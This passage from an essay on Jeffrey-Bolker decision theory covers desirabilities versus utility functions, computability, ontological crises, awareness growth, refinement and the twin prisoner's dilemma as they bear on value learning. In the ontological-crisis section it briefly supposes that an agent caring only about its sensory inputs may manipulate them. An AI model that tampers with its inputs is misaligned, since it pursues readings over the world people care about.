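Kosoy asks why a theory of rational preference should allow utilities like this. If u is computable, two histories that agree for long enough must have nearly the same utility. The button example breaks this rule, and an agent whose utilities break it may have no best plan. Suppose a press on day t were worth 10 − 1/t. Pressing tomorrow would always be slightly better than pressing today, but waiting forever would be the worst plan. Demski answers that he wants to allow as many coherent preferences as possible, to avoid ruling out any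 that people have. An agent with no best plan can still choose one that falls only slightly short of the upper limit. Pressing on day 100 is worth 9.99, and no plan is worth 10 or more.

Some human wishes seem to have this form. If someone wants humanity never to die out, no finite stretch of history can show that they got their wish. It is less clear that they care about the infinite future as such. They may care only about the next million years, and a computable function could capture that preference.

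Kosoy also asks how often an agent can compute its desirabilities when it can't compute u. In Kosoy's counterexample, coin tosses pick a computer program at random before the first day, and the button goes down on day n if the program halts after n steps. One can calculate the chance of a press on any particular day, because a program that halts within n steps can read only so much code, which leaves finitely many cases to try. But the probability that there will ever be a press is the probability that a random program halts. This number, Chaitin's constant or Ω, is not computable. The desirability of the certain proposition is

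10Ω − 10(1 − Ω) = 20Ω − 10

so it isn't computable either. For these beliefs, valuing propositions instead of worlds gains nothing.

### Recovering worlds from propositions

Another reply to Demski is mathematical. We can construct worlds and a utility function from the assumptions of Jeffrey and Bolker's theory, even though the theory assumes neither.

The worlds come from a theorem that Marshall Stone proved in the 1930s. It implies that every algebra of propositions has the same structure as some collection of sets. The members of these sets are points, and each point is a complete and consistent set of answers. For every proposition A, a point contains either A or "not A". If a point contains A and B, it also contains "A and B", and it never contains the impossible proposition. We can then identify each proposition with the set of all points that contain it. Anna's four cases give four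 points, one for each row of her table.

In Bolker's atomless algebra, no proposition picks out a single point. Completing the algebra doesn't create any smallest propositions, so they can't serve as worlds in the way Alex Mennen proposed in the discussion of Demski's essay. The points are ultrafilters, which are infinite collections of propositions. The proof that there are enough of them relies on a form of the axiom of choice, so it shows that they exist without giving a way to write one down. Fishburn, surveying theories like Bolker's that start from an abstract algebra, remarks that "no real harm is done" by imagining sets of points underneath.

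The set for an infinite disjunction "A₁ or A₂ or A₃ …" may contain points that belong to none of the Aᵢ. If P is countably additive, meaning that the probability of an infinite disjunction of mutually exclusive propositions is the sum of their probabilities, these extra points have total probability zero. Jamneshan and Tao (2020), in *Foundational Aspects of Uncountable Measure Theory*, construct a standard space of points for any algebra with such a probability. They describe the algebra as what remains of a space once its sets of probability zero are "deleted".

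The utility function comes from the Radon-Nikodym theorem, which Hoyrup, Rojas and Weihrauch (2011), in *Computability of the Radon-Nikodym derivative*, state for two measures. Applied to P and the weighted desirability Q, it requires that Q be zero wherever P is zero, which holds here. If Q is negative for some propositions, we can split it into a positive and a negative part and apply the theorem to each. The result is a function u on the points such that, for every proposition A,

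Q(A) = ∫ u dP, taken over the points in A

Dividing by P(A) gives V(A), which is therefore the average of u over the points where A is true.

We can think of the utility of a point as the limit of the desirabilities of ever more detailed propositions that are true at that point. For the history without a press, these desirabilities are 8, then 6.4, and so on down towards −10. If countably many propositions generate the algebra, the desirabilities converge to u everywhere except on a set of probability zero.

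Demski considers it an advantage of the propositional approach that agents don't have to obey countable additivity, since no finite number of checks could enforce it. Bolker's continuity axiom requires it, but a version of the theory that starts from the desirability formula can leave it out. Suppose the agent with the button still assigns the individual days probabilities that add up to 0.9, but gives "I press it some day" a probability of 0.99. However long it waits, the desirability of its situation never falls below 8, so it can put off pressing the button forever and remain hopeful. Even this agent has a utility function of a sort. Stone's construction supplies extra points at which the button is pressed but not on any particular day, and these points have a total probability of 0.09, which makes up the difference.

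### Computable desirabilities without a computable utility

Demski had heard that one could convert desirabilities into a utility function using ultrafilters, though he hadn't found the construction. He conjectured that the conversion could turn computable desirabilities into an uncomputable u. An example that Hoyrup and colleagues built for another purpose proves this conjecture. They describe it with intervals of numbers, but it is easier to follow with coin tosses.

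Someone tosses a fair coin forever. Meanwhile, a program prints the members of a set of numbers one by one, in no particular order. The set is one for which no program can test membership, such as the code numbers of all programs that eventually halt. If the first heads comes on toss m, the utility of the whole history depends on whether the program ever prints m:

- If it prints m at step s, the toss that comes s places after the first heads decides the utility, which is 1 for tails and 0 for heads.
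- If it never prints m, the utility is ½.

Running the program for N steps is enough to find the desirability of any particular sequence of N tosses. If the program prints m early enough for the deciding toss to be among the N, the desirability is 1 or 0. Otherwise it is ½, because either there is no deciding toss or it is a fair toss that comes after the first N. Every other proposition about finitely many tosses is a disjunction of such sequences, so its desirability is computable too.

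The utility function is not computable. To know whether a history is worth ½, we have to know whether the program will ever print m. Stopping after twenty steps doesn't solve the problem as it did with the button, because nobody can say in general how likely the program is to print m later. Hoyrup and colleagues prove that no program can approximate u to whatever average accuracy we ask for. Such a program would let us test whether m is in the set, because among histories with the first heads on toss m, u is always 0 or 1 if m is in the set and always ½ if it is not.

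More agents can therefore compute their desirabilities than can compute a utility function, as Demski suspected. This doesn't answer Kosoy's question about how often the difference matters, since both this example and the one with Chaitin's constant were deliberately built around an undecidable problem.

Work on a related problem suggests that ordinary cases are easier. In *On the Computability of Conditional Probability*, Ackerman, Freer and Roy (2010) construct two quantities whose joint distribution is computable, but no program can compute the distribution of one given the exact value of the other. They also show that the problem disappears when the known quantity has separate values, like the number of heads in ten tosses, or when a measurement contains well-behaved independent noise. Bolker's theory avoids part of the problem because it doesn't rank propositions with probability zero.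 If P(A) and Q(A) are computable and P(A) is above zero, a program can compute V(A) by division.

A practical system also needs to compute its answers quickly. Ackerman and colleagues note that conditional probabilities can be too slow to compute in practice, even when the number of cases is finite. For example, cryptography relies on functions that are easy to apply but very hard to reverse, so someone who sees an output may be unable to find a likely input in any reasonable time. Demski concedes that desirabilities can be just as intractable if the agent's beliefs are complicated enough.

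### What the recovered utility function can do

A utility function thus exists on paper for every agent that satisfies Bolker's axioms. It has much less content than reductive utility assumes.

The desirabilities determine u only up to sets of probability zero. In Bolker's algebra every world has probability zero, because we can divide any proposition that is true there into less and less likely ones. If we change the utility of one world from 10 to minus a billion, every desirability stays the same. Only averages over many worlds reflect the agent's preferences, so a machine that searched for the single best world would be optimising a number that those preferences don't determine. Each pair of probabilities and desirabilities that fits the ranking also has its own u, so Clara's u differs from David's.

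The points are complete only relative to the propositions in the algebra, so they aren't physical configurations either. If Anna starts to wonder about something new, such as whether the neighbours are moving out, each of her four points splits in two. The agent also never has to evaluate u, which we obtained as a limit of desirabilities it already had.

A real value learner stores finitely many propositions, and one could treat the most detailed of them as small worlds with utilities. The commenter who proposed the two-world description of the button thought that a utility function could reproduce anything Demski's agent did. The arithmetic is the same, but the numbers mean different things. If the 6 for "rain, umbrella" is a utility, it measures how much Anna likes that outcome, and no discovery should change it. If it is a desirability, it averages over whatever the description leaves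 out, so it should fall when she learns that the umbrella probably leaks.

Mennen thinks utilities describe people's thinking better than the propositional theory does. Mennen judges an action by considering what might happen, how likely it is and how good it would be, which the theory seems to leave out. But the theory is compatible with such reasoning. Anna can work out the value of a walk by dividing it into cases and averaging, as long as she allows that the cases could be divided further.

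### Richness and austerity

In *Subjective Naturalism in Decision Theory* (2025), Daniel Herrmann, Aydin Mohseni and Ben Levinstein give a different reason for preferring propositions. They want a theory for an agent who regards herself as part of the world she reasons about. The theory must be rich, covering everything she can consider, including her own acts, and austere, leaving out whatever she thinks impossible. Savage's theory fails both requirements. For example, it makes an agent rank an act that brings nuclear war if it rains and an alien attack if it doesn't.

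These conditions count against Savage's separation of acts, states and consequences more than against utilities over worlds. An ordinary probability space with a utility for each point can include points where Anna takes the umbrella and omit any she thinks impossible. Someone who accepts both conditions could therefore keep a utility function.

Herrmann (2023) sets out these conditions in *Naturalizing Decision Theory* and finds that Jeffrey's theory is austere but not quite rich. The agent has beliefs about what she will do, but the theory doesn't represent her judgement about which propositions are up to her. "I take the umbrella" and "it rains" are just two propositions in the same algebra. To fill this gap, Herrmann proposes that an agent sees herself as controlling a set of alternatives if her probabilities for them track their desirability.

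One reader of the 2025 essay objected that Savage's theory can be rich too, because a "state" can be anything that yields a consequence when combined with an act, including facts about the agent. But if a state can include "Anna leaves the umbrella at home", the theory needs a consequence for Anna taking the umbrella in a state where she leaves it at home, so it can become richer in this way only by becoming less austere.

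In a small example, Jeffrey and Bolker demand less of the agent than Savage does, although the same reader suspected they demand more because their agent must supply a more structured set of preferences. With four states and four consequences, Savage's agent has to rank 256 acts, while four cases give only fifteen propositions that could be true. Bolker's requirement that every such proposition can be split into more specific ones is strong, but Savage also needs infinitely many states.

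Another reader questioned whether an agent can have a probability for every proposition she seems to understand. Suppose someone wakes on seven days, each time with no memory of the others, and chooses between two envelopes. From the second day on, the money is in the envelope they did not choose the day before. If they always think it is probably in envelope 2 and choose that envelope, it will be in envelope 1 on nearly every day, and the reverse holds if they favour envelope 1. The reader concluded that "the money is in envelope 1 today" has no probability at all. The authors replied that a theory must first give "today" a precise meaning, and they accepted that some cases might still have no stable answer. The difficulty seems to come less from the word "today" than from how the person's choices affect what they should believe. Someone who chooses by tossing a coin each morning can consistently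 give the proposition a probability of one half.

For value learning, the most serious objection concerns regret. An austere theory leaves out whatever the agent is certain did not happen, but people often express their values by talking about such things. The authors give the example of someone who must choose one room from each of several pairs, where one room in each pair contains $100. After choosing an empty room, the person says, "I should have gone into the other one". The authors interpret this as a lesson about the next choice, if the rooms are similar enough for one result to be informative about another. They accept that not every such remark can be translated this way. "I wish my father had lived to see this" expresses a strong preference, but there will be no next time for it to apply to. A value learner that ranked only what people still thought possible could not represent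 that preference.

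## Learning new facts and new concepts

What people want often changes when they learn something. Some of these changes follow from the new information together with values they already had, but others don't. A value learner that can't tell the two kinds apart will either mistake every change in what a person wants for a change in their values or keep acting on wishes the person has good reason to drop.

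### Learning a fact

Bradley (2007), in *The kinematics of belief and desire*, gives the example of a lunch guest with hay fever. The guest enjoys eating outside, but there is often a lot of pollen at that time of year, and the host decides where to set the table without regard to it. Suppose the four cases are worth this much to the guest:

| | Low pollen | High pollen |
|---|---|---|
| Lunch outside | 8 | 0 |
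| Lunch inside | 4 | 4 |

Learning that E is true changes the desirability of A to V(A and E) if the agent's basic values stay the same, as Schwarz assumes in deriving the rule. If the chance of low pollen is 0.3, lunch outside is worth 0.3 × 8 + 0.7 × 0 = 2.4, so the guest hopes to eat inside. After learning that the pollen count is low, the guest values lunch outside at 8 and lunch inside at 4, and so hopes to eat outside.

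Bradley writes the new desirability as V(A and E) − V(E) + V(T), which keeps the certain proposition T at its old value. If lunch is equally likely to be outside or inside, the formula lowers both of the guest's new values by 2.8, to 5.2 and 1.2, without changing their ranking. Bradley's version measures how welcome further news would be. The simpler version also reflects the improvement in the guest's prospects, because it lets V(T) rise from 3.2 to 6.

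Either version is correct only if learning E leaves the agent's attitudes on the supposition of E unchanged. Bradley mentions someone who learns that there is a poisonous snake in the house by standing on it. That experience may change their other beliefs and wishes in ways that don't follow from the snake's presence. A value learner could look for such cases by asking people in advance what they would want if E were true. If their wishes after learning E differ from their answers, either they learned more than E or the experience affected them in some other way.

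### Learning without certainty

Experience often changes beliefs without making anything certain. The guest might look at the garden through a dirty window and conclude that the grass is probably not in flower. Jeffrey's rule for such cases, called probability kinematics, starts from a partition A₁, …, Aₙ whose probabilities have changed:

new P(B) = P(B|A₁) × new P(A₁) + … + P(B|Aₙ) × new P(Aₙ)

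Bradley gives a matching rule for desirability, shown here without the constant:

new V(X) = V(X and A₁) × new P(A₁|X) + … + V(X and Aₙ) × new P(Aₙ|X)

If looking through the window raises the probability of low pollen to 0.8, lunch outside is now worth 0.8 × 8 + 0.2 × 0 = 6.4, and lunch inside is still worth 4. The guest's preference has reversed, although the values of the four cases have not changed. A system that later discovers that some evidence was faulty can undo its effects, as long as no probability has fallen to zero.

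These rules don't cover every kind of learning. Bradley was once told that a magpie with young in its nest may attack anyone who disturbs it. Suppose he had put the probability of young at 0.5, and the probability of an attack at 0.2 if there were young and zero if there weren't. If he conditioned on "either there are no young or the magpie attacks", the probability of young would fall to 0.1 / 0.6, or one sixth. But a warning about how magpies behave is no reason to think that the nest is empty. Bradley proposes raising the probability of an attack given young and leaving the probability of young at 0.5.

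The rules take probabilities as input, so Bradley assumes unbounded desirabilities, which make the probabilities unique. Without this assumption, raising a probability to 0.8 can require different changes from two agents with the same ranking. If Clara and David, the two travellers, both became 80% confident that they would go left, Clara would have changed her mind more than David, and they would no longer rank every proposition alike.

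### Changing one's mind by thinking

An agent can also change its expectations without observing anything. Someone who studies a chess position for an hour may come to think that it is lost, though the rules and the position already determined the answer. Ordinary probability theory cannot represent this kind of learning, because it assigns every logical truth probability 1 from the start.

In *An Orthodox Case Against Utility Functions*, Demski therefore prefers to base the theory on logical induction, a method for assigning probabilities to statements not yet proved or refuted. It treats the probabilities as prices in a market where a share in a statement pays 1 if the statement is true. The prices may change in any way, provided that no trader with an efficiently computable strategy can make unlimited profits while risking only a limited loss. Demski applies the same standard to the agent's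 expectations of value. The agent then keeps estimating utility, and there need not be a function that assigns each world a utility.

This standard is easier to meet than full coherence, but it guarantees less. The agent with the button from the previous section might have a real reason to wait each day. Demski points out that a logical inductor could then wait forever while believing that it would eventually press the button, because logical induction doesn't guarantee correct beliefs about questions that no program can settle. He regards this as an alignment problem and leaves open how people could correct such a system through feedback.

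The method is also difficult to use for values. A market corrects a price because a proof or an observation eventually settles the bet, but no comparable event settles how good it was that a friend moved away. If people's later judgements settle such bets, the system learns to predict those judgements, whether or not they are wise.

### When the description of the world is replaced

A goal can lose its meaning when an agent adopts a better theory of the world. This problem is known as an ontological crisis, after de Blanc's (2011) *Ontological Crises in Artificial Agents' Value Systems*. In de Blanc's example, an agent that knows classical physics aims to keep a region at a certain temperature, defined by the movement of atoms. If the agent switches to a quantum theory whose basic description doesn't mention atoms, it can no longer evaluate any state.

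One could avoid the problem by defining the goal in terms of the agent's sensory inputs, which stay the same when the theory changes. De Blanc rejects this because people care about what happens in the world, and an agent that cares only about its inputs may manipulate them.

De Blanc's method translates the old utility function into the new model. In the test case, an agent wants to stand at the right end of a corridor that it believes has four squares, then discovers that there are five. The agent can see only whether it is at the left end, at the right end or in between. A program searches for probabilities that link each new square to the old ones, and each old square to the new ones, so that each model best predicts the movements and observations in the other.

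The best result linked each new end square to the corresponding old one, and the new middle square to each of the two old inner squares with a probability of about one half. The right end keeps its utility of 1 and every other square gets 0, which is the desired outcome. If the original goal had been to stand in the second square from the left, the new middle square would have been worth about 0.5. The translation thus takes a probability-weighted average of the old utilities, much as desirability averages the values of more specific cases.

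De Blanc calls the method ad hoc. It works only for models with finitely many states and takes too long for large ones.

Jeffrey and Bolker's theory suggests a simpler response. An agent that values "this room is at 20 degrees" doesn't have to define that proposition in terms of atoms. When it learns quantum theory, it can keep acting on the old value and later divide the proposition according to the new physics, just as it could divide a swim by water temperature. In the corridor, the agent can keep its value for "I am at the right end" in the same way.

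Dividing old propositions more finely works if each one is a disjunction of new ones. "I am in the second of four squares" is not such a disjunction, because there never were four squares. Someone who wanted to save souls and then stopped believing in them would have the same difficulty, because dividing the proposition more finely would not reveal what they should want now.

### New concepts can change old values

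Even when an old proposition can be divided, its value may change. Bradley thinks standard Bayesian theory is right only for agents who are aware of all their options and of every possibility relevant to evaluating them. Philosophers call the discovery of a new possibility "awareness growth".

Steele and Stefánsson, in *Belief Revision for Growing Awareness*, ask whether an agent should respond to such a discovery conservatively, by leaving unchanged whatever it doesn't directly affect. The best-known conservative rule, reverse Bayesianism, keeps the ratios between the old probabilities fixed. Steele and Stefánsson think it fails as a general rule. In one of their examples, someone takes their partner's behaviour as evidence of an affair until it occurs to them that the partner may be planning a surprise party. An affair should now seem less likely relative to the other possibilities they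 had already considered, even though they have learned no new facts.

The desirability of an old proposition can change too. Suppose "my partner is hiding something from me" was worth −10 because an affair was the only explanation that came to mind. If a surprise party, which would be worth 4, now seems just as likely, the proposition is worth 0.5 × (−10) + 0.5 × 4 = −3. It would be a mistake to adjust the values of the affair and the party to make them average −10.

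Anna Mahtani gives a case in which it is unclear even which propositions the old ones were. You think that every ten-pence coin has a lion on its tails side, so "tails" and "the lion lands face up" are the same proposition for you, with a probability of 0.5. Then you learn that some of the coins have Stonehenge on that side. "Tails" should keep its probability of 0.5, and "lion" should fall below it. Roussos (2024), in *Awareness revision and belief extension*, concludes from such cases that a rule for the probabilities first requires a theory of how the old propositions fit among the new ones. Likewise, if a system has stored a value for what turns out to be two propositions, it has to find out which one the person meant.

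Schipper (2025) defends reverse Bayesianism, a conservative rule, by showing that an agent who isn't fully confident in her probabilities may only appear to break it. The agent has several candidate sets of probabilities and applies the rule to each, but the new concept can change which set she finds most credible. This defense gives an observer little help in predicting what she will think next, so when a new concept bears on a stored value, a value learner will usually do better to ask her again.

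### Kosoy's objection and alternative

Kosoy thinks Jeffrey and Bolker's theory offers at best a hint of a solution to ontological crises. A complete solution would specify the language in which the agent forms its propositions and how observations change their desirabilities, and would include a proof that such agents behave well. Kosoy thinks Demski hopes to achieve all this with logical induction but hasn't yet shown that it can be done.

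The objection seems right about the theory as it stands. Bolker's axioms apply to a given algebra and don't cover a change from one algebra to another. The conditioning rules are more helpful than Kosoy allows, but they also assume that the agent already has the concepts it needs.

Kosoy's own theory, infra-Bayesian physicalism, keeps a utility function. The function scores a description of the world based partly on which computations are running, regardless of what physical material they run on. An agent that cares about people could keep its values when its theory of physics changes by looking for the same computations in the new theory. The agent's beliefs are roughly a set of probability distributions, and it judges each plan by its expected utility under the distribution that is worst for that plan.

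The theory's main drawback, according to Kosoy, is the monotonicity principle, which roughly means that the agent can't consider the world worse because an additional computation is running. Many people believe that a life of unbroken agony is worse than no life at all, and a utility function that obeys this principle could not represent their view. The theory also leaves part of the translation problem unsolved, because someone must still say which computations correspond to the things people care about.

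### Thinking before choosing

The basic operation in London and Mohseni's theory is refinement, in which the agent divides an act A into "A and B₁" and "A and B₂", where she had not considered B₁ and B₂ before. They also include a catch-all act, "something else", to cover acts she has not thought of at all, and she can divide it in the same way.

The agent doesn't know in advance what refinement will reveal, but she has probabilities for the possible results. London and Mohseni require her current value for the act to equal the value she expects it to have after refinement:

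U₀(A) = E[U₁(A)]

Under the refinement reflection principle, U₁(A) is the average of the values of the two finer acts, weighted by how likely each is given A.

Suppose Anna values a Saturday at the coast at 6 and a Saturday at home at 5. At the coast she could swim or visit the harbour, but she hasn't thought about which she would do. She expects one to be worth 8 to her and the other 4, and thinks each is equally likely to be the better one. She also expects that without further thought she would be equally likely to do either. The average is 6, so the principle holds. If she thinks first, she can plan the better activity and get 8.

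London and Mohseni prove that refining the best available act has positive expected value if thinking uses up nothing of value and the agent thinks the finer acts might differ in value. The proof uses the fact that the larger of two different numbers is greater than any weighted average of them. If each refinement uses up a fixed amount of value and the expected gains shrink, the agent should continue until the next expected gain is smaller than that amount.

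One definition in the paper does not fit this theorem. London and Mohseni at one point define the expected utility of an act as its probability times its utility, and choose the act with the highest result. If Anna thinks the coast and home equally likely, the coast scores 0.5 × 6 = 3 and home scores 2.5. After refinement, the two coastal plans score 0.25 × 8 = 2 and 0.25 × 4 = 1, both less than home, so she would stay at home because she had thought of two things to do at the coast. The theorem and its proof compare utilities without weighting them by the acts' probabilities, so the mistake doesn't affect them.

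The theorem also requires that the agent be able to choose between the finer acts. Dividing a swim into "with cramp" and "without cramp" doesn't let anyone choose to swim without cramp. The gain is also smaller if the agent would probably have chosen well anyway. If Anna were 90% sure to pick the better activity once she got to the coast, the trip would be worth 0.9 × 8 + 0.1 × 4 = 7.6 to her, and planning ahead would add only 0.4.

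### Why expect to be right on average?

The reflection principle requires only that Anna not expect to revise her present valuation in a known direction, even if that valuation is incorrect. If she were sure that an hour's thought would make her value the coast at 7, she would already have a reason to value it at 7. Steele and Stefánsson defend a similar principle for beliefs, and show that a bookmaker who knew how someone violated it could arrange bets that the person was sure to lose. They apply the principle only if the person expects to gain awareness and nothing else. Someone who expects a salesperson to guide their thinking has no reason to defer to the valuation they will end up with.

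People often don't meet this standard. Someone may know that they get excited about every holiday once they picture the details, but not correct for it beforehand. London and Mohseni's theorem describes what a rational agent can expect from reflection, so it doesn't show that reflection improves the choices of people like this.

Even for a rational agent, satisfying the reflection principle does not guarantee that the benefit is real. Suppose that swimming and visiting the harbour are both worth 6 to Anna, but her judgements of detailed plans are unreliable, so she rates one at 8 and the other at 4 at random. Her average rating is still 6, as the principle requires, but she chooses the plan she rated at 8 and gets only 6, so the apparent gain of 2 is not real. A value learner that asked people to rate many detailed options and chose the one they rated highest would tend to pick options that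 they had overrated.

Whether the principle holds also depends on which probabilities and utilities represent the agent. According to a footnote in the paper, these are unique if one adds unbounded utilities, comparisons of likelihood or judgements of equal confidence. The footnote doesn't cover the general case, in which Bolker's theorem allows a family of descriptions. Suppose Clara values an act at 0 and expects refinement to show that it is worth 1 or −1, with even chances. Her average is 0, as the principle requires. On David's scale, the two values become 0.667 and −2, which average −0.667 with even chances. The principle holds in both descriptions only if the chances of each result change along with the values.

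### Conflicts over coarse options

Refinement can also reduce conflict between values. If two of a person's values favor different options, a more specific version of one option may be best by both, and the person can choose it without deciding how much weight each value deserves.

London and Mohseni prove a related result for zero-sum games, in which one player's gain is always the other's loss. Suppose one player divides an action into two versions, which change both players' payoffs by amounts that average zero. The expected total payoff in the best equilibrium is then positive, where an equilibrium is a pair of strategies such that neither player would want to change their own if the other's stayed the same. London and Mohseni assume, among other conditions, that changes that help one player don't tend to hurt the other. The result depends heavily on this assumption. When two people divide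 a sum of money, distinguishing the notes from the coins doesn't increase their total gain, because every pound that one gains is still a pound that the other loses.

The arborist and the baker are in a better position. If the whole orange is worth 1 to each, half of it is worth 0.5. Once they notice that the arborist wants only the seeds and the baker only the rind, each can get everything they want, which doubles both payoffs to 1. If the arborist puts 70% of the orange's value on the seeds and 30% on the rind, and the baker does the reverse, each can still get 0.7. If they have the same priorities, dividing the orange by parts gains them nothing over splitting it in half.

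London and Mohseni state a general theorem that in such cases both parties can expect to do better after refinement. The theorem uses John Nash's solution to bargaining problems, which picks the division with the largest product of the two parties' gains. Their proof assumes that nobody loses under this solution when more divisions become possible, but this is false in general.

Suppose the baker cares only about the rind, in proportion to how much there is. The arborist cares equally about seeds and rind, but half the seeds are 90% as good as all of them, while half the rind is half as good as all of it. If each gets half the orange, the baker's payoff is 0.5 and the arborist's is 0.5 × 0.9 + 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.7, so the product is 0.35. After they look more closely at the orange, Nash's solution gives all the rind to the baker and all the seeds to the arborist. The payoffs become 1 and 0.5,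 and the product rises to 0.5, but the arborist is worse off than before.

The conclusion about expected payoffs still holds in the simpler case where the parties' positions are symmetric and half of any component is worth the same fraction of the whole. An equal split then gives both parties the same payoff, and a larger product requires a larger total. Since neither party has an advantage beforehand, each can expect half the increase.

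## Valuing news and choosing acts

London and Mohseni assume that an agent chooses the act she values most. By this rule, a system that has learned how desirable each proposition is, including propositions about acts, should choose the act with the highest desirability. The rule worked for the student deciding whether to study, but it is far more controversial when an act is only a sign of a good result.

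### The twin prisoner's dilemma

Broome discusses a case in which twins, here called Anna and Ella, must each act nice or nasty, and each cares only about her own payoff. The first number in each pair is Anna's payoff.

| | Ella acts nice | Ella acts nasty |
|---|---|---|
| Anna acts nice | 5, 5 | 0, 7 |
| Anna acts nasty | 7, 0 | 1, 1 |

The twins can't influence each other, but they think alike. Suppose that, whichever way Anna acts, the chance that Ella does the same is 0.9. Jeffrey's formula then gives

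V(Anna acts nice) = 0.9 × 5 + 0.1 × 0 = 4.5

V(Anna acts nasty) = 0.1 × 7 + 0.9 × 1 = 1.6

Anna should therefore be much happier to learn that she will act nice than that she will act nasty. Yet she gets more by acting nasty whatever Ella does. She gets 7 instead of 5 if Ella acts nice, and 1 instead of 0 if Ella acts nasty. In game theory terms, acting nasty dominates acting nice.

The twins don't have to be very similar for this conflict to arise. If the chance that they act alike is r, acting nice is worth 5r and acting nasty is worth 7 − 6r, so acting nice is the better news whenever r is above 7/11, or about 0.64. Broome thinks such cases are common. A purely self-interested worker does better by staying out of a union, since they get the benefits without paying dues. But if other workers think much the same way, joining is a sign that many of them will join too.

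### Two rules for choosing

Evidential decision theory recommends the act that would be the best news, so it tells Anna to act nice. Causal decision theory tells her to weigh results by what her act would bring about. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes several versions. In David Lewis's, the agent considers a partition of dependency hypotheses K₁, …, Kₙ, each of which specifies how the things she cares about depend on what she does. The causal value of an act A is

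U(A) = P(K₁) V(A and K₁) + … + P(Kₙ) V(A and Kₙ)

Jeffrey's formula for V(A) is the same except that it uses P(Kᵢ|A) instead of P(Kᵢ). The two formulas can therefore differ only when the act is evidence about which hypothesis is true.

The two hypotheses in Anna's case are that Ella will act nice whatever Anna does and that Ella will act nasty whatever Anna does. If Anna thinks they are equally likely, acting nice has a causal value of 2.5 and acting nasty has a causal value of 4. If the probability that Ella acts nice is p, the causal value of acting nasty is 1 + p higher than that of acting nice.

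Studying is still the better choice under the causal formula. Suppose the probability is 0.8 that the student will pass only if he studies, 0.1 that he will pass either way and 0.1 that he will fail either way, and that his choice is no evidence about which of these is true. Studying is then worth 0.9 × 8 + 0.1 × (−2) = 7 and loafing is worth 0.1 × 10 = 1, the same values that Jeffrey's formula gives.

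The dispute began with Newcomb's problem. You can take only a closed box, or take both it and an open box that contains a thousand dollars. A reliable predictor has already put a million dollars in the closed box if it expected you to take only that box, and nothing if it expected you to take both. Taking only the closed box is better news, because it is evidence that the million is there, but taking both gets you a thousand dollars more whatever the closed box contains. In *Prisoners' Dilemma Is a Newcomb Problem*, Lewis argued that the prisoner's dilemma consists of two Newcomb problems, one for each prisoner.

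Evidentialists point out that people who follow their rule end up richer. If pairs like Anna and Ella act alike nine times out of ten, those who act nice get 4.5 on average and those who act nasty get 1.6. Causal theorists answer that every nice player would have got more by acting nasty, and that some situations reward irrational people. They can also grant that someone who expects to face Newcomb's problem should turn herself into a one-boxer before the predictor makes its prediction. In the twins' case, such preparation would help Anna only if it changed Ella too.

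A medical example favours the causal side. In the 1950s the statistician Ronald Fisher suggested that a gene might incline people to smoke and separately make them more likely to get lung cancer. Smoking does cause cancer, but Jeffrey's *Decision* works through what a smoker who believed Fisher should do. Suppose the smoker has a 30% chance of carrying the bad variant of the gene. Carriers have a 90% chance of continuing to smoke and a 20% chance of getting cancer. For everyone else the chances are 50% and 1%. The chance of cancer is then 9.3% given that the smoker continues and 2.5% given that they quit.

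Suppose life without cancer is worth 100 with cigarettes and 95 without them, and life with cancer is worth 1 with cigarettes and 0 without them. Continuing to smoke then has a desirability of 90.8, and quitting has a desirability of 92.6. But a smoker who knew which variant they had would prefer to continue, by 4.2 if it was the bad one and by 4.96 if it was the good one. Someone who quit because quitting was better news would give up a pleasure to get a favourable sign about a gene they had carried since birth.

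### Are these real decisions?

Jeffrey eventually concluded that such problems are not genuine decisions. While people deliberate, their probabilities for their own acts change until they settle on one. In an ordinary decision, the probability of each result given each act stays the same throughout. For Fisher's smoker, the probabilities of smoking and of cancer given each variant of the gene stay the same instead. As the smoker becomes surer which variant they have, the chance of cancer given smoking and the chance given quitting converge until they are equal, and the reason to quit disappears. In Jeffrey's view, the smoker is trying to find out what they have already decided.

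He also thinks the usual descriptions of these problems contain too much information. Suppose the 0.9 holds in both directions, so that if Ella acts nice, the chance that Anna does is also 0.9. The odds that Anna acts nice are then (0.9 / 0.1) × (0.1 / 0.9) = 1, which makes the probability 50%. Her deliberation should be able to change that probability, but if it does, at least one of the conditional probabilities must change too.

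This is a good reason not to treat the 0.9 as fixed, but it doesn't settle what Anna should do. Jeffrey admits that the smoker, who may have tried to quit many times, differs from someone facing Newcomb's boxes, who can surely choose to take one or both. Anna seems to be in the same position as the person facing the boxes.

Jeffrey had earlier proposed that a choice should be ratifiable, which means roughly that it should still look best to someone who has settled on it. If Anna has settled on acting nice, the chance that Ella acts nice is 0.9, and switching to nasty would have an expected value of 0.9 × 7 + 0.1 × 1 = 6.4 instead of 4.5. If she has settled on acting nasty, switching to nice would have an expected value of 0.5 instead of 1.6. So only acting nasty is ratifiable. But we get this result only by assuming that Ella's choice would stay the same if Anna switched. Joyce (2007), in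 *Are Newcomb problems really decisions?*, argues that valid arguments of this kind presuppose causal decision theory.

### Value without advice

Broome thinks these cases may refute Jeffrey's theory as an account of choice but not as an account of value. Anna ought to act nasty, but it would be better for her if she acted nice, and she would be right to be pleased to learn that she would. Broome calls the preference for acting nasty decisional and the preference for acting nice valuational. He says that causal decision theory cannot recognise valuational preferences. That seems too strong, because Allan Gibbard and William Harper, who developed an early version of the causal theory, defined a quantity for each kind of preference and used only one of them to guide choice.

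A value learner that ignores the distinction will misinterpret people's choices. If Anna acts nasty and the system assumes that people choose whatever would be the best news for them, it will infer that she would rather hear that she will act nasty. But her choice shows that she thinks acting nasty will get her more, whatever Ella does.

Broome adds that valuations must eventually give reasons for decisions, but that the connection can be indirect. For example, a government may work out how good various alternatives would be for its citizens and then make its own choice. Similarly, a value learner learns another party's values and then chooses its own acts.

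Suppose a family is waiting for news of a patient, who is equally likely to be mildly or seriously ill. The hospital calls in a specialist in 90% of serious cases and 10% of mild ones. These are the values of the four cases for the family:

| | Mild illness | Serious illness |
|---|---|---|
| Specialist | 9 | 4 |
| No specialist | 8 | 1 |

The specialist helps in both conditions, but for the family "the hospital calls a specialist" has a desirability of 0.1 × 9 + 0.9 × 4 = 4.5, while "the hospital doesn't call one" has a desirability of 0.9 × 8 + 0.1 × 1 = 7.3. A system that chose the act that was the best news for the family would never call a specialist. An evidentialist would reject this policy too, because the system knows how ill the patient is and should use its own beliefs about the patient. Given those beliefs, calling the specialist is more desirable in either condition.

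### One framework for both rules

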